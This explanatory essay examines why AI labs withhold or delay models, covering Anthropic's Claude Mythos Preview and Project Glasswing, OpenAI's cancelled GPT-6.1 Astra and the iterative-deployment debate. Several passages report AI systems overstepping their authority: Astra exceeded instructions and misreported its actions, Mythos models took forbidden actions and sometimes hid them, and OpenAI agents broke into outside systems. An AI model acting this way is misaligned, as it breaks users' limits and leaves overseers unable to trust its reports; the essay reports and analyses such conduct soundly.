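Nobody knows how often withheld models really are dangerous, because there have been few public cases and outsiders seldom learn whether the model was. People who disagree only about a lab's honesty can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same announcement, which helps explain why arguments about withholding so easily become arguments about the lab. A lab's past conduct is some guide to its honesty. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does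 the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see from outside.

### When is it marketing?

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that people accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself) when it informs the public about AI risks and argues for regulation. Critics also called the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview a marketing exercise.

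A critic who claims that a lab withheld a model for publicity has to show that the lab would probably have withheld it even if it had thought the model harmless. Showing that the lab benefited from the attention isn't enough, because almost any decision about a famous model attracts attention.

A critic who says a lab withheld a model for publicity needs to explain why withholding it would bring in enough extra publicity to make up for the lost sales. A lab can get publicity for a dangerous model while selling it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra despite the model's "Critical" hacking rating. A lab that only wanted to impress people could do the same and keep the revenue.

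A lab may lose few sales by withholding a model. It may not have enough computing power to serve a large model to millions of people, or it may plan to sell restricted access to a few rich customers. In that case, even modest publicity could make withholding a harmless model worthwhile. A critic who can show that the lab had little to lose has a better argument than one who only points to the amount of press coverage.

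The reason the lab gives for withholding a model also matters. Saying that the model is too powerful flatters the lab's engineers and may make customers want the model more. A lab looking for free advertising is unlikely to say instead that the model misleads its users, because that claim has neither effect.

Amodei's Race to the Top is supposed to work by rewarding labs for responsible behaviour with better recruits, and sometimes with customers and good press. But the more a lab gains from withholding a model, the less the public can infer about its motives from that decision. If the race succeeded completely, selfish and conscientious labs would withhold the same models. The public would be safer, but would need another way to tell which labs to trust.

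### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March.

CSET read the delay in releasing Claude as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up revenue for as long as it waited. On this reading, waiting until another company had released a comparable product showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid setting off a race between labs. The delay is evidence about Anthropic's priorities but little evidence that Claude was dangerous, because a lab worried about a race would have had the same reason to withhold a harmless chatbot.

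The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. ChatGPT's success makes Anthropic's delay look very expensive now, but few people foresaw that success. If Anthropic did not expect to lose much, its decision is weaker evidence of how much it cared. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, a user called Archimedes asked whether a later delay by Anthropic might be "safety-washing", in which the company presented its normal schedule as a precaution. The question appears in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One could ask the same about 2022, when Anthropic was a young company with no product on sale and outsiders could not tell how soon it would otherwise have had one ready.

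Anthropic's delay contributed little to public discussion because hardly anyone knew about it. The company explained its decision in March 2023, after the delay had ended, in the middle of a long document on its website, and CSET concluded that the signal had gone largely unnoticed. People could still discuss the delay as a precedent, but they could not press other labs to follow it while it lasted.

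### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra attracted much more notice. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from October, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news and OpenAI then confirmed it. The company said it would work on making its next models safer instead of releasing this one.

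The accusation of marketing is fairly weak here. OpenAI's Saachi Jain said that the model had become less lazy, but few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution, since one of its agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal in June and others had broken into Hugging Face in July. It may have withheld the model to protect its reputation. A lab that withholds a model for fear of another scandal must think the model could cause one, so this motive would make the decision stronger evidence that the model is dangerous.

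It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale on 3 September and remained on sale, so the only revenue OpenAI lost was the extra that a better model would have brought in. The company also gave up a launch close to its developer conference, which may have hurt it more.

The scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre mostly thought OpenAI's concern was sincere. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short. He also wanted a way to find out how OpenAI had reached its decision, and independent oversight of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision one small step and asked for government-led regulation. He said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see.

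People could reasonably conclude that OpenAI believed the model had a serious fault and, at least this time, put fixing such faults ahead of an October launch. They learned much less about the fault itself. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what Jain meant by "staying within scope and authorization". He took it to mean that a system should respect limits on what it may do even when crossing them would help it reach its goal. That reading is sensible, but it covers anything from an agent opening a file it was not supposed to read to one emptying a bank account.

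Andrea Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it. The comparison is a good argument for OpenAI's decision. But people need to know how often such failures happen to judge how worried to be about AI agents, and Baronchelli found that this information was missing. OpenAI could have made the same announcement whether the agent exceeded its authority once in 100 tasks or once in 100,000. If a company gave an agent 1,000 tasks a day, the first rate would mean ten incidents a day, and the second about one every three months.

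People also needed a rate to judge GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. Kanchwala reports in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* that OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. Customers could feel reassured about the older model if the gap was large, but if it was small, they had reason to ask how narrowly the older model had passed.

OpenAI itself may not have known the answers to some of these questions. Baronchelli said his group's research shows that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict how they will behave together, because group size can change the outcome. Barez added that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause. So even OpenAI's full test results would have left some uncertainty about how the model might fail in use, though they would have given outsiders far more information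 than the decision alone.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In his September essay, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

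Delaying training is different from withholding a model, because no finished model exists yet. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. But most of the argument that followed was about the six-week training delay.

Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November, after raising a record $81 billion. When the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose by about 7 per cent, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors evidently did not see the news as a disaster. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence that restraint is profitable, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had been circulating over the weekend. The strength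 of the signal also depends on what Anthropic expected the delay to cost when it made the decision, and it could not have counted on the shares going up.

Anthropic had other reasons to want good publicity. Nolan notes that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company under this much criticism might well announce a delay it had already planned. For example, Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining models and been about to spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway.

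Other commenters on StanislavKrym's post thought this unlikely. Jacob Young argued that after such a public statement, someone inside Anthropic would blow the whistle if the company were secretly racing ahead. In the language of *Decoding Intentions*, Amodei had tied his hands. This argument works best when a promise is specific enough for employees to notice if the company breaks it. "No pretraining of the next model before January" passes that test fairly well, but "a higher standard of safety" does not. The argument also doesn't answer Archimedes' suggestion, because a company that had no plans to start pretraining before January would be keeping its word.

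RogerDearnaley, another commenter, pointed to the company's other sacrifices. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to explain as part of a normal training schedule. They are an installment cost, since Anthropic loses those people's work on new models for as long as they stay in their new jobs. Thousands of employees can check the numbers more easily than outsiders can.

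In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic was delaying one training run without stopping its research, and adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

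Both claims could be true, since a lab can lose six weeks of sales of its next model while its researchers lose very little time. A small effect on safety does not prove that the gesture was insincere, because a real sacrifice can do little good. But the estimate suggests that the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. If research continued almost as before, Anthropic kept most of its technical lead, one of the most valuable things it had to lose.

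In his announcement, Amodei gave outsiders specific proposals to examine, and they did so within two days. In the main one, he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. Amodei was not reporting a failure, so the public learned nothing about how a particular model fails. He also did not show how far Anthropic's existing security and alignment had fallen short of the standard he now wanted.

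The AI Futures Project expects the waiting period to matter more than the training delay. It estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

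Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test Amodei's proposal against his own goal. In September he had argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They estimate that the 60-day wait he proposed would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted would delay it by 37. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. The result depends on the AI Futures Project's assumptions, so it does not independently confirm that group's estimates.

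## Publishing findings about a withheld model

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it published a system card of about 245 pages, so anyone could read about the model in detail although very few people could use it. Its November announcement contained no findings about a particular model.

Anthropic was worried by Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in every major operating system and web browser, and to write exploits (programs that use those flaws to break in). The same skills help people who defend software, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, hoping they would start fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

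### What Anthropic published

Anthropic named this restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, restricted that use to cybersecurity, and promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

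The system card covered much more than hacking. Anthropic also reported how much the model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, whether it could greatly speed up AI research, how often it misbehaved, and what researchers saw when they examined its internal states. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. Readers could therefore tell that the company was worried mostly about hacking.

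Anthropic also published less flattering results. In rare cases, its models had taken actions they were clearly not allowed to take, and in even rarer cases they seemed to hide what they had done. The company admitted discovering oversights late in its evaluation, which could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. The day after publication, it corrected its summary of an outside group's findings and removed a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to Mythos Preview.

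Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. Readers therefore learned why Anthropic withheld this model, but not what a future model would have to do for Anthropic to withhold it, which limits the decision's use as a precedent.

### What it kept back

Anthropic withheld the weights of Mythos Preview and described its training data only in general terms, as a mixture of material from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also withheld the details of nearly all the flaws the model had found. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that over 99 per cent of those flaws had no patch yet, so publishing the details would have shown attackers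 where to break in. This information hazard mostly disappears once maintainers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes.

Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They described in full a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. For others, they published hashes of the reports. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a document, but nobody can recover the document from the code, and even a small change to the document produces a different code. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw. Outsiders could then check the report against its hash to confirm that Anthropic had written it before publishing the hash. Until then, they could not tell from the hash whether the flaw was serious, or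 even real.

### The missing error rates

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was one of the first critics. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* reports her objection that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates, meaning how often the model flags a flaw that does not exist, and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She also thought that withholding the model served the company's image while it "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". However, Ajder, another commentator in the article, found the claims substantial and did not regard the announcement as security theatre.

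Khlaaf was right about the error rates. The closest figure Anthropic gave in April was for severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, but Mythos Preview had screened its findings before people saw them. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called what the public had seen a "highlight reel" and pointed out that without knowing the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, nobody could judge how much skilled human work the model would still need.

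Anthropic published better figures on 22 May, well inside its 90-day deadline, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software, all of which the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 of these, or 90.6 per cent, were real.

The reviewers confirmed only 1,094 of them as high or critical, so the model had overrated about 31 per cent of the real flaws. The 89 per cent agreement in April had suggested a smaller problem, and Carlini and colleagues had used it to project the number of serious flaws among the unreviewed findings. The two samples may have contained different mixtures of flaws, so the comparison is only rough. Maintainers disagreed with the model even more. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to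 Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

After 45 days, Anthropic answered the objection about error rates, which gave critics evidence that its April account had been too optimistic. People could correct the company without using the model because Anthropic had published both a specific claim and the later results that undermined it.

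Anthropic did less to answer the objection about existing tools, because in April it mostly compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. In one test using known flaws in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That is a large improvement, but a company that already scans its code with other software cannot tell from it how many more flaws Mythos Preview would find.

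The best early evidence on that question came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its developers had already scanned with several AI tools. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model's report described about twenty bugs clearly, with "barely any false positives", but that earlier AI tools had each led to more fixes. Stenberg's team accepted only one of the five findings that the report listed as confirmed vulnerabilities, and it was minor.

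Curl was an unusually hard test because experts have examined it more thoroughly than almost any other program. Earlier tools had also already searched for the remaining bugs, so the last tool used was likely to lead to fewer fixes. Still, the evidence came from someone with no reason to flatter Anthropic, and it concerned software whose code anyone can read.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

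Khlaaf's complaint about independent validation was too sweeping, because Anthropic let some outsiders test the model, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also ran a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

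Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the average number of steps is probably a better guide to the gap between the models. AISI also cautioned that the simulated networks had no defenders, that the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off alarms, and that it had been given access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

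These results would leave readers with a more limited fear than Anthropic's announcement, in which the company warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. AISI did not contradict Anthropic, which was describing what might happen as such abilities spread. But outsiders now had a specific result to debate, from testers who did not work for the lab.

In May AISI tested a newer version, the one Anthropic's partners were using. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that this version completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The April report was accurate for the earlier version, but it understated the capabilities of the model that about 50 organisations already had.

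The Decoder also describes tests by the security company XBOW, which assigned ten experts to them. The experts found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, but that it was expensive, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often produced results that were as good or better for less money when given more time. Khlaaf had asked for this kind of comparison, though XBOW compared Mythos Preview with other AI models rather than with traditional security tools.

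Anthropic decided who could test the model, but these testers still published its weaknesses as well as its strengths. Schneier and Khlaaf could not repeat the experiments, so they had to take the testers' word for the results.

### Could small models do the same?

Some critics tried to check Anthropic's claims with other models. Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, which uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities and therefore competes with Project Glasswing. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed the relevant code to eight small, cheap models, most with open weights. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered this and a similar report, and concluded that Mythos Preview's lead in finding vulnerabilities was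 smaller than Anthropic had implied.

Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, and Fort acknowledged that he had not tested the models on the harder task. After a reader raised the problem of false alarms, he also gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. They had spotted the original flaw in every run, but they also reported a vulnerability in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs.

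Suppose a program consists of 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a flaw. A model that flags all ten, and also two-thirds of the sound ones, will flag 6,670 pieces, and someone then has to find the ten real flaws among them. The small models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, since the repaired code closely resembled the flawed version. But the example shows why Fort's first result was not enough to determine whether small models can replace Mythos Preview. Fort thinks the system built around a model, including the part that filters out its mistakes, matters more than the model.

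Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, objected that the claims were not new. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude Opus 4.6, which it was selling, had found over 500 serious, previously unknown flaws. Newport thought the important question was how much better Mythos Preview was, which he found hard to judge because Anthropic had kept the model private. He could compare their published scores on a standard test, 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, but a single test measures only a narrow set of skills.

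In June the research group Epoch AI gathered all the public evidence it could find, about fifteen tests, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model can write exploits. Their combined results put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal because they looked at results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the tests sceptics cited did not measure the ability Anthropic had called new, namely finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws.

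Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a great advance at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The sceptics therefore had good reason to doubt that the model was a great advance at finding flaws, but little reason to doubt its advance at exploiting them.

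Other critics suspected that Anthropic wanted publicity, or that it lacked the computing capacity to offer the model to everyone. The capacity theory is plausible, since Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Once partners had used up their credits, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote. By contrast, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

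Anthropic's motives for withholding the model matter less because people have AISI's results as well as the company's decision. Even if Anthropic was short of processors or enjoyed the press coverage, those results are just as good evidence that the model can break into networks.

### What happened to the flaws

One way to judge Anthropic's decision is to count the software repairs that organisations made during the head start. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported in November that Glasswing had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. The figure came from Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities.

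Garrity had used a ledger in which Anthropic lists individual findings and marks 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared his count with Anthropic's summary dashboard, which gives 629. The dashboard figure also includes flaws that maintainers have repaired without replying to Anthropic's report. Neither figure includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, which is more than Garrity's total.

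Anthropic has changed the dashboard several times, most recently on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), but outsiders kept copies of the earlier figures. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the first version to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Garrity recorded the September version. The dashboard's figures cover open-source software and include findings by other Claude models.

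| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Share of reviewed findings that proved real | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 421 | 629 |

According to the dashboard, maintainers fixed another 208 flaws between September and November, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 15 new fixes in that period, and Garrity concluded that fixes had stalled. Even with 208 new fixes, progress was slow. By November, maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

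The rising share of real flaws is also less reassuring than it looks. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had asked them to prioritize those that seemed most serious. The firms count a flaw as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it. Garrity found 1,654 duplicates in the ledger and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

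The 94.2 per cent does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly, without an independent check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Stenberg's experience suggests that unchecked reports can be much less accurate. Of the 45 reports he received about curl, he had examined 34. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and not yet decided on the other nine. Curl is heavily audited, however, and may not be typical.

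Garrity also argues that the flaws were not very dangerous. He tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. But defenders found and reported these flaws first, and if the programme worked perfectly, attackers would exploit none of them. The low count is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would have done with the model.

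Possible flaws were found faster than people could handle them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had been able to review about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked it in May to send reports more slowly. Flaws also remain dangerous after they are patched, because many users install updates late and attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos produced working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws that Firefox's developers had just patched.

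Probably the most useful thing the public learned from the affair is that AI can now find flaws much faster than people can repair them, so restricting a model for a few months does not give maintainers nearly enough time. Anthropic's critics and supporters both know this because Anthropic published the numbers, even though they were awkward. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the data seemed fishy and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. By November, Garrity could point to particular entries that did not make sense.

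### Effects on officials and the public

Governments reacted quickly. Anthropic was already talking to US officials about Mythos Preview when it announced the model. Officials met the heads of banks to discuss it, and the UK government wrote to businesses. In its report, AISI urged organisations to install security updates promptly, control who can use their systems, and keep proper logs. By June, according to Axios, the Trump administration was starting to carry out a new executive order on AI security.

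It is hard to say how much of this was due to Mythos Preview, because other models were also getting better at hacking and the administration might have acted anyway. The British response is easier to trace, because AISI based its advice on its own test results. Businesses could use those results without understanding the model. For example, *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains the tests to its business readers.

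Restricted access also let some governments learn much more about the model than others. The Decoder reported in May that the US government was testing Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic was blocking access for China and apparently the European Union. European officials could read the findings of Britain's AISI, but they had to ask Anthropic or wait to learn about anything AISI had not tested.

The findings themselves seem to have affected software companies. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing prompted many organisations outside the programme to scan their code with models already on sale. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for them. These companies could not use Mythos Preview, but they knew from the news that AI could find old flaws in well-tested software. That news would have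 been just as useful if Anthropic had released the model.

Refusing to release Mythos Preview probably increased attention more than it added evidence. The closest comparison is Newport's, with Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic was selling when it made a similar claim about it. If people took much more notice of the claim about Mythos Preview, the refusal may be part of the reason. But Mythos Preview had also found thousands of flaws instead of hundreds and was far better at exploiting them, so the comparison does not show how much of the added attention came from the refusal and how much from the stronger results.

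It is less clear what the wider public learned. Schneier complained that many news outlets had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, until it became common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He thought this was false, while Epoch AI considered it uncertain and thought the claim about exploits was better supported. People who saw only headlines would have missed the distinction between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, although Anthropic and its testers had published enough to draw it.

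Polling the same people about AI and hacking before and after April would show whether their opinions had changed, but not why, since they would have heard about the test results and Anthropic's decision to withhold the model on the same day. To separate the two effects, a researcher could tell one group about the test results, another about the decision, and a third about both.

Withholding the model delayed the day when anyone could use such a model, which no published finding could have done. The length of that delay depends on other developers. In July AISI reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was about as good at hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. AISI warned that this gap could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview had made.

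### The June releases

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had developed safeguards strong enough for the release of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

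By 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic was able to go ahead because of its safeguards, not because the repairs were complete. This was consistent with its statement in April that it would need better safeguards before a wide release. But anyone who thought the delay would last until the world's software was safe would have been mistaken.

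The release let far more people take part. Customers could see how good the new models were at ordinary work and could look for ways round the safeguards, which only a restricted group had been able to test before. They still could not check the models' ability to carry out attacks, which people had been arguing about since April, because Opus 4.8 answers when a customer asks Fable 5 for help with an attack. On a test in which models have to complete a long attack from start to finish, Epoch AI lists success rates of 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8, 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5.

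In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to its most capable models with fewer blocks on hacking tasks. A sceptic who qualifies can now test the disputed ability directly, though Anthropic decides who qualifies.

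## Whether people learn about risk by using released models

When Claude Fable 5 went on sale, anyone could compare what Anthropic had written about its models with their own experience of using one. Some people in AI think this kind of experience teaches the public more about risk than any system card. Users can test whatever worries them instead of having to trust the lab's choice of tests, and independent researchers can look for faults that the lab missed. Schools, employers and regulators can adjust to one model before a stronger one arrives, which is hard to do with a model they have only read about.

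If people learn about risk by using released models, a lab that withholds a model deprives the public of knowledge that no report can replace. But this follows only if public use reveals important risks that private use would not.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this view iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable systems, watches how people use and misuse them, and applies what it learns to the next one. In March 2025, it explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it wanted to understand misuse better, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI in the meantime.

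The policy makes most sense if AI improves gradually. People who have used one model then have a fair idea of what the next one might do wrong. If a model is far ahead of its predecessors, experience with them is a poor guide to its faults, and the first mistake may be a serious one. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

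Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was not convinced that each release would be a small step. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. Mythos Preview illustrates his doubt, because a customer who had used Claude Opus 4.6 would not have expected its successor to be so much better at writing exploits.

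OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. By 2025 the alternatives it had in mind included limiting a model to trusted users, or releasing technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-2

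OpenAI's 2025 post used GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking. The company argued that if AGI arrives suddenly, all anyone can do beforehand is practise by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI seems to have softened this passage soon after publishing it. The version that Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls the caution "disproportionate" rather than "outsized", and the later version adds that such caution yields safety lessons.

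Miles Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is how iterative deployment works. He also said that none of this caution was based on expecting a sudden jump to AGI.

There is some evidence for each side. OpenAI's staff did want the GPT-2 decision to get researchers used to withholding work, which sounds a lot like practice. But people can practise for a danger that grows gradually, so Brundage may still be right that nobody was expecting a sudden jump. His description fits the period from May 2019 onwards better than February, when OpenAI had not yet announced a schedule for releasing the larger versions.

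Brundage was more worried about the future. He thought that under the post's burden of proof, anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company should "just keep shipping". If labs learn about danger mainly by releasing models, this rule would be circular, because a lab would have to release a model to get most of the evidence that could justify delaying it.

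OpenAI's account has some merit, because people are bad at predicting how a new technology will cause harm. In a 2024 reflection on GPT-2 that Willison quotes, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the model, warned that it is hard to know when an imagined risk will materialise, at what scale and how severely. He said this is a big problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify policy now. Experience with a model can correct bad guesses, but a lab can get some of that experience from a few partners, as OpenAI did from its four university groups.

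### ChatGPT and public attention

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 best supports the view that the public learns from releases. OpenAI describes it as a "Rorschach test" for people in the field. Those who expected sudden progress thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

ChatGPT was not much of a technical surprise. OpenAI had finished training the series of models behind it early in 2022. Developers had been able to sign up for the older GPT-3 without a waiting list since November 2021, but most people had never heard of it. ChatGPT was free, and anyone who could type a question could use it.

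The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In November 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38 per cent in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and had risen to 52 per cent by August 2023.

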